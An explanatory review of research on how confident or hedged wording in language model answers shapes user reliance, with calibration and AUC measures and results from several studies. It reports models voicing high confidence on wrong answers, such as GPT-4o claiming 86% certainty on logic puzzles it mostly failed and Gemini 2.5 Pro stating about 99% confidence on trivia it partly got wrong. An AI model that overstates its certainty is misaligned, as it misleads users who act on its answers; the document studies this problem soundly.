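# How the confidence of a language model's wording changes what users and raters believe

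## What is confident wording, and how is its effect on people measured?

Confident wording is any phrasing that makes an answer sound certain. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, answers questions in ordinary prose, which usually gives some hint of how sure the writer is. The effect of this wording matters because readers often have little else to judge an answer by. The model computes a probability for each piece of text it produces, but chat interfaces do not normally display it.

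Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, illustrate the problem using a question about the capital of Mauritania. A model could answer "It's Nouakchott", "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott", or "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott". All three answers are correct, but a reader who doesn't know that must decide whether to use the answer or check it, and the wording changes what they have to consider. If the model simply states the answer, the reader has to guess what the lack of any comment on certainty means. If it says "100% certain", the reader has to judge whether this model is right more often when it expresses certainty than when it uses other phrasings. If it says "I'm not sure, maybe", the reader has to decide whether the doubt is enough reason to look the answer up.

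Linguists call words and phrases that express certainty or uncertainty epistemic markers. A marker of certainty is a strengthener, a marker of uncertainty is a weakener or hedge, and an answer with no marker is a plain statement. To see which markers models produce, Zhou and colleagues sent 125,244 queries to nine 2023 models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families and sorted the phrases in the responses. They identified 76 strengtheners and 105 weakeners. The most common strengthener was "I am confident", and the most common weakener was "I'm not sure".

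Some phrases fit neither group. "I'm fairly certain" expresses certainty but weakens it, and Zhou and colleagues classify such phrases separately, as weakened strengtheners. Terminology also varies between papers. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, use "epistemic marker" only for expressions of caution or indecision, and treat the absence of a hedge as a special marker.

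### Three kinds of confidence

"The model was confident" can mean at least three things, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

A language model's internal confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer. The model generates text in small units called tokens, and at each step it computes a probability for every candidate token. For multiple-choice questions, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, read internal confidence directly from the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D, rescaled to sum to one. For short free-form answers, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability of "true".

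Verbalized confidence is how much certainty a model's output expresses, either in words ("I'm fairly sure") or as a number ("80%"). Human confidence is the probability a person assigns to the answer being correct, judging only from the text.

Any two of these can disagree. Internal and human confidence part ways in a toy case from Steyvers and colleagues: the model gives its chosen option, C, a probability of 0.46, and a person who has read the model's explanation puts the chance that C is right at 0.95. (The correct option is A.)

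For internal against verbalized confidence, researchers have built a score. *MetaFaith* (2025) splits a response into its separate assertions, rates how decisively the wording puts each one, and compares that rating with the model's internal confidence in the same assertion:

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|\mathrm{dec}(A_n)-\mathrm{conf}(A_n)\bigr|$$

Its example sentence, "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961", contains two assertions. Suppose the wording rates 1.0 for the first and 0.4 for the second, because of "possibly", while the model's internal confidence is 1.0 and 0.9. The gaps are 0 and 0.5, so the mean gap is 0.25 and the score is 1 minus that, or 0.75. A score of 1 would mean that the wording matched the model's internal confidence throughout. The score doesn't depend on whether Obama was born in 1961, so a model can score 1 and still be wrong.

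This score rates decisiveness as a human reader would, but a model might use "perhaps" in its own consistent way, and the word could then still inform readers who had learned that usage. Liu and Cohan tested this possibility on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, over 11 sets of questions. For each marker, they computed the model's average internal confidence in the sentences containing it, then checked how well that average predicted internal confidence in new sentences with the same marker. For GPT-5, the prediction was off by an average of 0.11 within one set of questions and 0.26 when applied to a different set, so its usage was loosely consistent but changed with the subject. The order of a model's markers by internal confidence tended to be similar across sets, though much of that similarity came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. When unhedged sentences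 were excluded, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27.

A model may also have usable information about its accuracy that its stated confidence does not reflect. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) finds such information in models' internal activations. Asking a model to solve a problem and rate its confidence at the same time made the mismatch worse. The internal directions for accuracy and stated confidence went from weakly aligned (a cosine similarity of +0.26, where 1 means the same direction) to opposed (−0.63).

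Verbalized and human confidence differ because words are vague. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) collects studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. The same phrase also suggests a higher probability when it describes a more common event. Even near-synonyms can differ a lot. When Zhou and colleagues asked people whether they would rely on an answer beginning with a given phrase, 52% said yes to "I'm pretty sure it's" and 80% to "I'm pretty certain it's". But only about 25 people judged each phrase, so these figures represent roughly 13 and 20 people, too few to support a firm conclusion about any single pair. One reasonable response to this vagueness, from *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), is to represent a statement's confidence as the spread of probabilities that different readers might perceive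 in it, rather than as one number.

Internal confidence is the least settled of the three because it depends on how it is measured. Liu and Cohan asked each question repeatedly and counted how often the new responses avoided contradicting the original one, rather than using token probabilities. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) applied three estimators to the same texts, the long chains of reasoning that recent models write before answering. On a set of very hard expert questions, the model QwQ-32B had an average internal confidence of 0.82 by a method that uses the network's hidden states, 0.61 by token probabilities and 0.70 by repeated sampling. It answered 11% of the questions correctly. The estimates differ partly because of scale, since the token method divides a raw score by eight and clips the result to between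 0 and 1. Even so, a claim that a model "knew" it was unsure is hard to interpret without knowing which estimator was used.

### Where people's judgments enter training

People affect a model's wording as well as respond to it. Developers start from a base model, which has learned to continue text, and usually fine-tune it on examples of instructions and good responses. The next stage is preference training, in which raters compare two or more answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, so that it can score answers no rater has seen. They then adjust the language model to produce answers that score well. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is the best-known form of preference training; some later methods train directly on the raters' choices, without a reward model. Raters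 only compare texts, whereas users act on an answer and face the consequences if it is wrong. If raters favour a feature of style for reasons unrelated to accuracy, the model learns to produce it, as Steyvers and colleagues point out for long, detailed explanations.

### Reliance, calibration and discrimination

Reliance means acting on the model's answer without checking it, and overreliance means doing so when the answer is wrong. Underreliance means rejecting or needlessly checking an answer that is right. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish these behaviours from trust, which is an attitude. A person in a hurry, for example, may rely on a system they distrust. Raees and Papangelis (2026) make the same distinction in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, their review of 22 experiments, and warn that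 trust questionnaires do not show whether people rely on the right answers.

Belief needs two other measures because a person's confidence can be inaccurate in two ways. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. If someone is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers they rate at 0.7 are right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level.

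The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{conf}(B_m)-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, and $N$ is the total number of answers. An ECE of zero means perfect calibration. Because the formula uses absolute values, ECE alone does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

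For discrimination the standard measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is easiest to understand as a lottery. Draw one correct and one incorrect answer at random. The AUC is the chance that the correct one received the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half:

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{1}{N_{+}N_{-}}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\Bigl[I(C_i>C_j)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,I(C_i=C_j)\Bigr]$$

$N_{+}$ and $N_{-}$ are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers, $C_i$ and $C_j$ are the confidences given to a correct and an incorrect answer, and $I$ is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. An AUC of 0.5 means that confidence separates correct from incorrect answers no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means that it separates them perfectly. AUC serves the same purpose as psychology's measures of metacognitive sensitivity, such as meta-d′, and *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in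 Medical Reasoning* (2026) applies both kinds of measure to language models.

For example, a model gives ten answers, six of which are right. A reader gives eight of the answers a 0.9 chance of being right, and five of those are. The reader gives the other two a 0.5 chance, and one of them is right.

In the 0.9 bin, accuracy is 5/8, or 0.625, so the gap is 0.275. In the 0.5 bin, accuracy is 0.5, so there is no gap. The calibration error is 0.8 × 0.275 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.22.

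For the AUC, six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 5 pairs (a right answer at 0.9 against the wrong one at 0.5), the two tie in 16, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 3. Counting each tie as half, the AUC is (5 + 8)/24, or 0.54, barely better than guessing. The tie rule matters because people favour round numbers, which makes ties common. The formula that Steyvers and colleagues print has no term for ties. Applied literally, it would give this reader 5/24, or 0.21, which would wrongly suggest that the reader tends to be more confident in wrong answers than in right ones.

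Suppose the reader acts only on the answers rated 0.9. The reader then accepts three of the model's four wrong answers and leaves one of its six right answers unused. Depending on the denominator, overreliance can validly be reported as 75% of the wrong answers, 30% of all answers or 37.5% of the answers acted on.

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) stresses that calibration and discrimination are separate. A second reader who rates all ten answers at 0.6 has a calibration error of zero and an AUC of 0.5, so the ratings are perfectly calibrated but don't help find the errors. A third reader who rates every right answer at 0.95 and every wrong one at 0.85 has an AUC of 1 but a calibration error of 0.37, assuming the two ratings fall in different bins. The third reader's ratings are far too high, but anyone who noticed the pattern could use them to catch every mistake.

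### How the experiments work

In late 2023, Zhou and colleagues ran experiments in which participants saw a question about a country's capital and chose whether to use the response of an imaginary AI agent called Marvin or look the answer up later. The researchers picked obscure capitals so that participants would have to judge by the wording. In the first experiment, 25 people judged 106 questions each and saw only the opening of the response, such as "I think it's…", never the capital itself. This isolates the effect of the wording very well. Because participants saw no answer that could be right or wrong, the experiment measures reliance but cannot measure overreliance.

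Further experiments, each with 25 new participants, added complete answers, feedback over 50 rounds and a score. Participants gained a point for relying on Marvin when the answer was right, lost one when it was wrong, and scored zero for looking the answer up. Relying on Marvin therefore has a positive expected score whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong, so someone who is 55% sure of it and someone who is 99% sure should both rely on it. Their choices show only whether they think the answer is more likely right than wrong, not how sure they are. The reader in the worked example would score 2 points (5 − 3) by relying only on the answers rated 0.9, and the same by accepting all ten (6 − 4), so using the ratings would not improve the score.

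Looking up an answer takes time outside the laboratory. In this experiment, participants who chose to look one up gave up only the chance of a point and didn't have to do the search, which probably makes them look more careful than users are. Their pay did not depend on their score. Zhou and colleagues also excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to remove people who clicked at random, but this may have removed some honest participants who read the markers differently. They recruited only people in the United States. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reuses the design in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, again showing participants only the beginning of the response.

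One way to measure the effect is to ask people how likely an answer is to be correct. Steyvers and colleagues did this with 301 people in the United States, who saw questions with explanations written by GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o, all models from before 2025. Some participants saw the model's default explanation. Others saw versions that the researchers had prompted to sound unsure, somewhat sure or sure, at three lengths. Because participants gave probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers, the researchers could compute expected calibration error (ECE) and area under the curve (AUC) for both the participants and the model's internal confidence on the same questions. They call the difference in ECE the calibration gap and the difference in AUC the discrimination gap, and they did find a calibration gap.

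The design doesn't measure how people act on an answer. Someone who estimates a 0.7 probability that an answer is correct might use it to settle a bet but check it before taking a pill. The choice of questions also affects the results. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately sampled questions across the range of internal confidence, which lowered accuracy to 55% for GPT-3.5 and 50% for PaLM2. A person whose expectations come from easier, everyday questions will look overconfident on such a set, so the size of the calibration error depends partly on the sample. Full explanations also mix wording with content. The prompts for unsure explanations sometimes produced reasons for doubt along with the hedge, and a participant who lowered their estimate may have been responding to the reasons. One condition guards against this by reducing the text to the confidence marker and the answer ("I am not sure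 that the answer is [A]").

In the simplest version, participants read the model's answer and then give their own. Steyvers and colleagues included this step for the multiple-choice questions, and in 82% of cases people chose the same option as the model. This doesn't show how often people relied on the model, because some might have picked that option unaided. Probably few would have in this experiment, since crowd workers without specialist knowledge get only about 35% of similar questions right, but with easier questions such people could account for much of the agreement.

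The remedy is to collect an answer before the model's answer appears and another one afterwards. Psychologists developed this arrangement, the judge-advisor design, to study how people take advice from each other, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use some such sequence. For a question with a right and a wrong answer, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists the four outcomes that are informative:

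| First answer | Model's answer | What the person does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps own answer | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Switches | Correct reliance on AI |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps own answer | Incorrect self-reliance (a form of underreliance) |

Researchers then report how often people switch overall (the switch fraction) or, better, how often they switch when the model is right and how often they keep their own answer when it is wrong. For numerical estimates, they use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the model's.

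The newer design, which records people's answers before they see the model's, cannot measure reliance when the two answers already agree. It therefore leaves out people who start with a wrong answer and then read a confident endorsement of it, a case worth studying. Older studies, which look only at the final decision, count this case as overreliance. Answering first may also change behaviour, because it makes people think about the question before the model's text can influence them, and few people do that before opening a chatbot.

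All three designs assume that the model gives a single answer, which is either right or wrong, and that the user makes a single decision. Ibrahim and colleagues object that real use is rarely this simple. A response may be partly correct, a user may reject its recommendation but adopt its argument, and influence can build up over a long conversation. They propose additional measures for such cases, including how much of the model's text users keep in their own drafts and whether users click through to the sources when researchers have planted an error in the response.

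## Does confident wording make people believe an answer more?

Psychologists studied how people respond to confident advice long before chatbots could give it. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who judged how likely each of several stocks was to rise. The moderate adviser was reasonably well calibrated, while the extreme adviser was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the extreme adviser. In the second and third, the advisers' confidence also affected how knowledgeable the students thought the advisers were. Taking confidence as a sign of knowledge is called the confidence heuristic.

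Tenney and colleagues (2007) found that confident witnesses lose credibility once listeners learn that they made an error. But a person who asks a chatbot something they can't check may never learn that its answer was wrong.

### "I am sure" against "I am not sure"

In their Experiment 2, Steyvers and colleagues tested the effect of a language model's wording on 179 of their 301 participants. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 explained their answers to multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o (in fact the smaller gpt-4o-mini) explained its short answers to trivia questions. Each participant saw 40 questions, each with an explanation in one of three wordings: "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure".

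For all three models, participants' confidence was lowest after "not sure", higher after "somewhat sure" and highest after "sure". At each step the Bayes factor was above 100, which means the data were over 100 times more probable if the wording made a difference than if it made none. Participants agreed moderately about how much the versions differed, with an average correlation between two people's ratings of about 0.55 for the multiple-choice questions and 0.34 for the trivia.

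The researchers showed each question about equally often with each version of the explanation, so the wording gave no information about whether an answer was right. Participants' estimates still changed with the wording. This was understandable, because "I'm sure" is useful evidence from a speaker who is usually right when sure, and nothing in the procedure indicated that confidence was uninformative here.

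The explanations sometimes differed in more than how confident they sounded, because the prompts called for reasons to be unsure as well as a hedge. One question was about what two carts have in common immediately after they collide and stick together. The model correctly chose A, velocity. The short "not sure" explanation from GPT-3.5 gave a bad reason to doubt A and ended by stating that the correct answer was D. Participants who trusted A less may have been responding to that claim rather than to the uncertain tone.

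In a further experiment with 81 people, Steyvers and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 their own default explanations and told them to rewrite these as if not sure, somewhat sure or very sure, rather than asking for reasons to be unsure. For the colliding carts, the unsure rewrite kept the original argument almost word for word and put "I am not entirely sure, but I believe" in front of it. When the researchers kept only the estimates where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, human AUC was 0.68 for GPT-3.5 and 0.69 for PaLM2, compared with about 0.6 for default explanations. This selection would hardly have helped if participants had ignored the wording, so tone probably has its own effect.

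These designs may still exaggerate the effect of confident wording. Each participant read a mix of confident and unsure explanations one after another, so they could fairly easily tell what the researchers were varying, and some may have adjusted their ratings because the task seemed to call for it. Someone who reads a single answer can't make that comparison.

### Longer explanations

Experiment 2 also varied length. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The shortest version contained only the marker and the answer, about nine words. Participants were more confident after long explanations than after short ones (a Bayes factor of 25, pooling all three models), and more confident after short explanations than after the marker alone (a Bayes factor above 100).

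The longer explanations did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the marker alone, both close to the 0.5 of pure guessing. They were this low partly because the researchers had assigned the confident and unsure wordings without regard to accuracy. The Bayes factor for the difference between the two AUCs was 0.23, so the data were about four times more probable if length did not affect how well participants told right from wrong.

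Steyvers and colleagues conclude that participants processed the explanations at a shallow level and took length as a sign of accuracy. They point to a similar bias in peer review, where people find longer reviews more persuasive even if the content stays the same. But the step from nine words to about 30 has a simpler explanation, which is that the longer version gives a reason for the answer and so differs in more than length.

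The comparison between short and long explanations is cleaner, but it also has a problem. The long "not sure" explanation for the colliding carts begins with doubts about A, then returns to A as the most likely answer. If other long explanations did the same, they expressed less doubt overall than the short ones, and some of the apparent effect of length is due to wording.

### What people learn from a model's ordinary explanations

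In Experiment 1, the other 122 participants read explanations that the models wrote without any instruction about confidence. The table compares these participants' estimates with the models' internal confidence on the same questions.

| Model | AUC, internal confidence | AUC, human confidence | ECE, internal confidence | ECE, human confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.104 | 0.264 |
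| PaLM2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.154 | 0.291 |
| GPT-4o (mini) | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.141 | 0.165 |

When one answer was right and another wrong, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75% of the time. Participants' confidence was higher for the right one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' probabilities therefore contained much information about accuracy that participants did not get from the explanations. Some of this gap could arise if the researchers computed these rates (AUC) without credit for ties, which are much rarer among token probabilities than among people's estimates.

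The calibration results are less uniform. Human calibration error was well above the model's for both sets of multiple-choice questions, mainly because participants were overconfident. For the trivia questions, the two errors differed by only 0.024 and were in opposite directions, with the model's internal confidence somewhat too low. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that users consistently overestimated the models, which fits the multiple-choice results much better than the trivia results.

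The choice of unusually hard questions does not explain the overconfidence well. Selection reduced gpt-4o-mini's accuracy the most, from 85% on a sample of 5,000 questions to 63% on the ones people saw, but human calibration error was lowest for that model. PaLM2 had the highest human calibration error, though selection hardly changed its accuracy (51% before, 50% after). Human calibration error was higher for models with lower accuracy on the chosen questions, as one would expect if people had roughly the same confidence in all three models and the explanations did little to correct it. With only three models and two kinds of question, the evidence for this is suggestive at best.

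### Why a plain statement sounds certain

Many answers express neither confidence nor doubt. Zhou and colleagues included plain openings such as "The answer is" in their first experiment with the imaginary agent Marvin, in which 25 people chose whether to rely on Marvin's answer or look it up themselves. They relied on confidently worded answers 89% of the time, plain statements 86% of the time and hedged answers 9.5% of the time.

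Reliance on plain statements was within three percentage points of reliance on statements with strengtheners, even though a plain statement gives no indication of certainty either way. If readers had treated plain statements as neutral, the figure would have fallen somewhere between those for hedges and strengtheners. Readers probably took plain statements as confident because people usually mention their doubts in conversation, so listeners assume that a speaker who mentions no doubt has none.

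That assumption works only if the speaker mentions doubts. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine models questions in 2023 without requesting any expression of confidence, only about 5% of the answers contained an epistemic marker. The models omitted hedges from both right and wrong answers, so a missing hedge was very weak evidence that an answer was right. A reader who made the assumption would have treated nearly every answer as confident.

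Zhou and colleagues interpret their result in this way, but their experiment can't distinguish this explanation from the possibility that people accept an answer unless something warns them not to. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to compare people's probability estimates for "The answer is A" and "I am sure that the answer is A". Steyvers and colleagues tested the second sentence but had no plain version of the same length. The distinction may not matter much for whether people check answers, since under either explanation they mostly don't check an answer that has no hedge.

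The 9.5% figure for hedges also comes mostly from emphatic ones, because most of the hedges in the experiment combined an expression of doubt with a "maybe", as in "I'm not sure, maybe it's". Only 4% of participants relied on that phrase. Milder phrases divided the participants, with 16% relying on "Maybe it's" alone, 32% on "I would lean it's", 36% on "I'm somewhat confident it's" and 44% on "I think it's".

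### What "very likely" means

A reader who meets a phrase like "it is likely" has to judge how sure the speaker is and how far to trust a speaker who is that sure. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) isolated the first judgment. They tested 14 phrases by showing 94 people sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and asking how probable Maria thought it was, from 0 to 100 in steps of 5. Participants couldn't know whether the boss had two pets, so their own knowledge couldn't affect their answers.

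As a group, the participants gave higher numbers to more confident phrases, in the order that earlier research had found, but individuals varied a lot. Two randomly chosen participants gave a phrase the same number only 17.6% of the time. A typical individual's average for a phrase was about 9 points away from the group's.

Belem and colleagues gave the same task to ten language models. Seven of them, including GPT-4 and Gemini, agreed with the group better than the average participant did. The models did worse when the sentences contained facts they could check. If Maria thought a statement was "likely" to be true, the models tended to rate her confidence lower when the statement was false than when it was true, although "likely" describes her opinion in both cases. The difference averaged 7 points for the six best models and was much smaller for people.

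This matters when someone uses a model to summarise a source. In June 2024 the researchers asked ChatGPT to write headlines for two passages with the same structure, both of which called a finding "probable". The headline for the passage on human activity causing climate change used "conclude", while the one for the passage on early vaccination and autism used "suggests possible link". Most readers would welcome the second change, but neither headline reported how sure the scientists in the passage were.

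The work above concerns how models interpret other people's phrases, but Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, studied the phrases models use for their own answers. They compiled the average probabilities that people attach to 115 phrases from psychological studies since 1967, with about 336 ratings per phrase. They then fitted a second set of values for GPT-4o, choosing the numbers that best predicted whether its answers to science questions were correct. The table below shows both sets of values, along with the share of people who relied on the closest matching phrase in the Marvin experiment.

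| Phrase | Average probability people give it | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers | People relying on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| confident | 0.90 | 0.84 | 92% |
| very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 | 56% |
| sure | 0.83 | 0.84 | 88% |
| likely | 0.66 | 0.00 | 68% |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 | 44% |

Duan and colleagues describe this as a fundamental misalignment between people and GPT-4o. The direction may well be right, but the fitted numbers don't measure what a phrase means when GPT-4o uses it. The fitting used only whether answers were correct, and it pulled the values of similarly spelled phrases closer together. The value of zero for "likely" can't be a sensible reading of the word. All the values listed for GPT-4o are whole multiples of 1/31, from exactly 0 to exactly 1, which suggests that they are rescaled scores and not probabilities. If so, the 0.36 for "very likely" shows little more than that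 the phrase ranked low among GPT-4o's markers as a sign of a correct answer.

Duan and colleagues also tested whether the confidence values people assign to phrases could separate the models' right answers from their wrong ones when applied to the phrases in those answers. The values did better than chance in seven of the eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, where the AUC was 0.41 (0.5 is chance). On those problems, a reader who understood GPT-4o's phrases as people normally do would have trusted its wrong answers slightly more than its right ones.

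In the last column of the table, 56% relied on "It's very likely it's" and 88% on "I'm sure it's", although people give "very likely" and "sure" almost the same probability. This is weak evidence, because the probabilities and the reliance figures come from different people in different decades, the reliance figures come from only 25 people, and "It's very likely it's" is clumsy English. But if the difference is real, people respond to more than the probability a phrase conveys. "I'm sure" also commits the speaker to the answer more than "very likely" does.

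### Greetings, earlier answers and subject

The same phrase can have more or less effect depending on its context. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Rel-A.I.* by adapting the Marvin game. Participants again saw a question and only the opening of the response, but each person now played with two or more agents that differed in a single respect. The researchers ran three experiments, each with 50 new participants in the United States.

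In one experiment, two agents used the same epistemic markers, but one also began half of its responses with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!". The greetings raised ratings of the agent's warmth by an average of 33% and of its competence by 8%, but reliance rose by only 1.7%. The paper's abstract reports a much larger figure, 30% more reliance on models that people see as more competent, which comes from comparing participants who thought the greeting agent competent with those who didn't. The researchers did not vary competence, so people who rated the agent highly may already have been more inclined to rely on it.

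The second experiment varied how confident the agent usually was. Both agents answered the same 30 geography questions and used moderate phrases such as "I'm pretty sure it's" for 20 of them. For the other ten, one agent used strengtheners and the other used hedges. Participants relied on the moderate phrases 52.4% of the time when the confident agent used them and 57.4% of the time when the unconfident one did. (The text of the paper gives 49% and 54%, the same difference.) "I'm pretty sure" sounds less confident from an agent that usually says "I'm certain" than from one that usually says "maybe".

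Participants rated the unconfident agent lower on competence, 2.45 out of 5 against 3.35, and were far less willing to work with it again. But they relied more on its moderate phrases, so perceived competence can't fully explain reliance, despite the correlations in the greetings experiment. The reported significance test doesn't show whether the five-point difference would recur with other people, because its 1,998 degrees of freedom correspond to two sets of 1,000 random redraws from the data, not to 50 participants. Increasing the number of redraws makes a test of this kind more significant.

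The third experiment varied the subject. Participants relied on moderate phrases 58.5% of the time for university mathematics and 49.6% of the time for law. They relied on hedges 14.6% of the time for mathematics and 7.3% for law. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people still think of computers as machines that are good at calculation. The mathematics questions may also have been harder for participants to judge or look up. One asked whether a polynomial satisfies Eisenstein's criterion, which few people would know how to check.

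In all these comparisons, the marker affected reliance far more than its context did. Changing the subject from law to mathematics moved reliance by 7 to 9 points for the same type of marker. Within either subject, reliance differed by about 76 points between strengtheners and hedges.

### When wording is all a reader has

Gaps that large partly reflect the design of the experiments. In the Marvin games, the responses differed almost only in their opening phrase, so participants who distinguished between them had to rely on the wording. The 90% figures show that people understand the markers and will act on them, but are a poor guide to how much the markers would influence someone who already has an opinion or another source to check.

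The participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues had more to read, but little more basis for judging whether an answer was right. When they chose a different answer from the model's on a multiple-choice question, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. People who rated their own knowledge of a topic above 50% were no better calibrated than the others, and in the GPT-3.5 experiments their AUC was 0.600 against 0.579, a difference that could easily be chance. Few of these people can have had real expertise, so the result doesn't tell us how a doctor would respond to a confident answer about medicine. I expect knowledge to weaken the effect of wording, but none of these experiments tests this.

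The first Marvin experiment had only 25 participants, but the Rel-A.I. experiments repeated its main result with new people, which makes the small samples less worrying. In the Rel-A.I. experiment on earlier answers, 50 participants relied on responses with strengtheners 95% of the time and on responses with hedges just under 10% of the time. Several of the same researchers ran both studies with the same list of phrases, so the repetition supports the numbers but doesn't show whether the result depends on the format. Steyvers and colleagues provide a more independent check. They used real model output, asked for probabilities instead of choices, and also found that people believed confident wording more than hedged wording.

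All of this evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, and from English speakers in the United States. The age of the models is a limited concern, since Marvin was imaginary and the phrases "I'm certain" and "maybe" have not changed. But readers may have changed. Most people in 2023 had used a chatbot for a few months at most, and those who have since caught one in a confident mistake may now trust "I'm certain" less, as the mock witnesses' listeners did.

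## How often do people rely on wrong answers that are worded confidently?

Confident wording does harm when the answer is wrong and someone accepts it. In the one-shot experiments, people accepted most confident answers when they had no other information to judge them by, so the amount of harm depends largely on how often models give wrong answers in confident wording.

### Confident errors in the models of 2023

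Zhou and colleagues counted such errors between June and November 2023, in the same survey that produced their list of markers. They took 284 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and gave each question to nine models using 49 prompts. One prompt contained only the question, eight asked for an explanation, 24 asked the model to say how certain it was, and 16 asked for both.

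When models were given only the question, few of their answers contained a marker of certainty or doubt. Asking for an explanation raised the share to 16%, and asking about certainty raised it to 65%. On average, 20% of the answers to the longer prompts contained a strengthener, which expresses certainty, and 14% contained a weakener, which expresses doubt. Six of the nine models used significantly more strengtheners than weakeners. Claude-2 was more balanced, and two of the smaller models, LLaMA-2 7B and Claude Instant, used more weakeners than strengtheners.

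Answers with a strengthener, such as "I am certain," were wrong 47% of the time, compared with 68% for answers with a weakener and 75% for random guessing. The strengtheners therefore gave some information about accuracy, but a reader who accepted every answer that had one would have accepted almost as many wrong answers as right ones.

The 47% figure partly reflects how the prompts were worded. Several included an instruction to express certainty, such as "Using expressions of certainty, explain your thought process step by step", and a similar number included an instruction to express uncertainty. A model that follows an instruction to sound certain will do so whether its answer is right or wrong, and the 47% figure combines results from all the prompts. Also, only 17% of the wrong answers contained a strengthener.

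### Newer models, measured in numbers

Those nine models are several generations old. The broadest evidence on newer ones comes from *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* by Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026). They registered their plan in advance and tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. Each model had to give the probability that its answer was right. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

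That gap of nine points conceals large differences between models and between kinds of question:

| Questions | Model | Stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law-school logic puzzles | GPT-4o | 86% | 36% |
| Law-school logic puzzles | o3 | 82% | 97% |
| True-or-false trivia | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 85% |
| True-or-false trivia | o3 | 83% | 86% |
| Reading comprehension | GPT-4o | 79% | 93% |
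| Reading comprehension | o3 | 76% | 98% |

GPT-4o got nearly two thirds of the logic puzzles wrong while claiming to be 86% sure. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before it answers, claimed too little confidence on both the puzzles and the reading questions. (The puzzle set is small, with 86 questions left after cleaning.)

The trivia result for Gemini 2.5 Pro comes closest to the problem of confident errors. The model got 15% of the questions wrong, and its stated confidence averaged 99.35%. Even if it gave 100% for every right answer, its confidence in the wrong ones must have averaged at least about 96%, so a user who saw those numbers would have had almost no warning that an answer was wrong.

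Michael and colleagues attribute much of the pattern to what psychologists call the hard-easy effect. As questions get harder, confidence falls less than accuracy, which produces overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones. To isolate the effect of difficulty, they asked the models to predict a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and to estimate the probability that the prediction was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the correct probabilities. The models' estimates averaged 34% for being within one year, when the true figure was 10%, and 81% for being within 20 years, when the true figure was 92%.

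On this task, the reasoning models' stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48 for the ordinary chat models. Memory may explain some of this difference, because Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 appeared to draw on specific values from the life tables in about 71% of their responses. The hard-easy effect remained when the researchers removed every response that showed signs of such recall.

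In another test, the models rated their confidence in answers that the prompt presented as their own earlier work. Only 52% of the answers were correct, but Claude Sonnet 4's confidence averaged 96%, while o3's averaged 54%. Two models from the same year could therefore differ greatly in whether they warned of an error, and o3's result shows that the task was possible.

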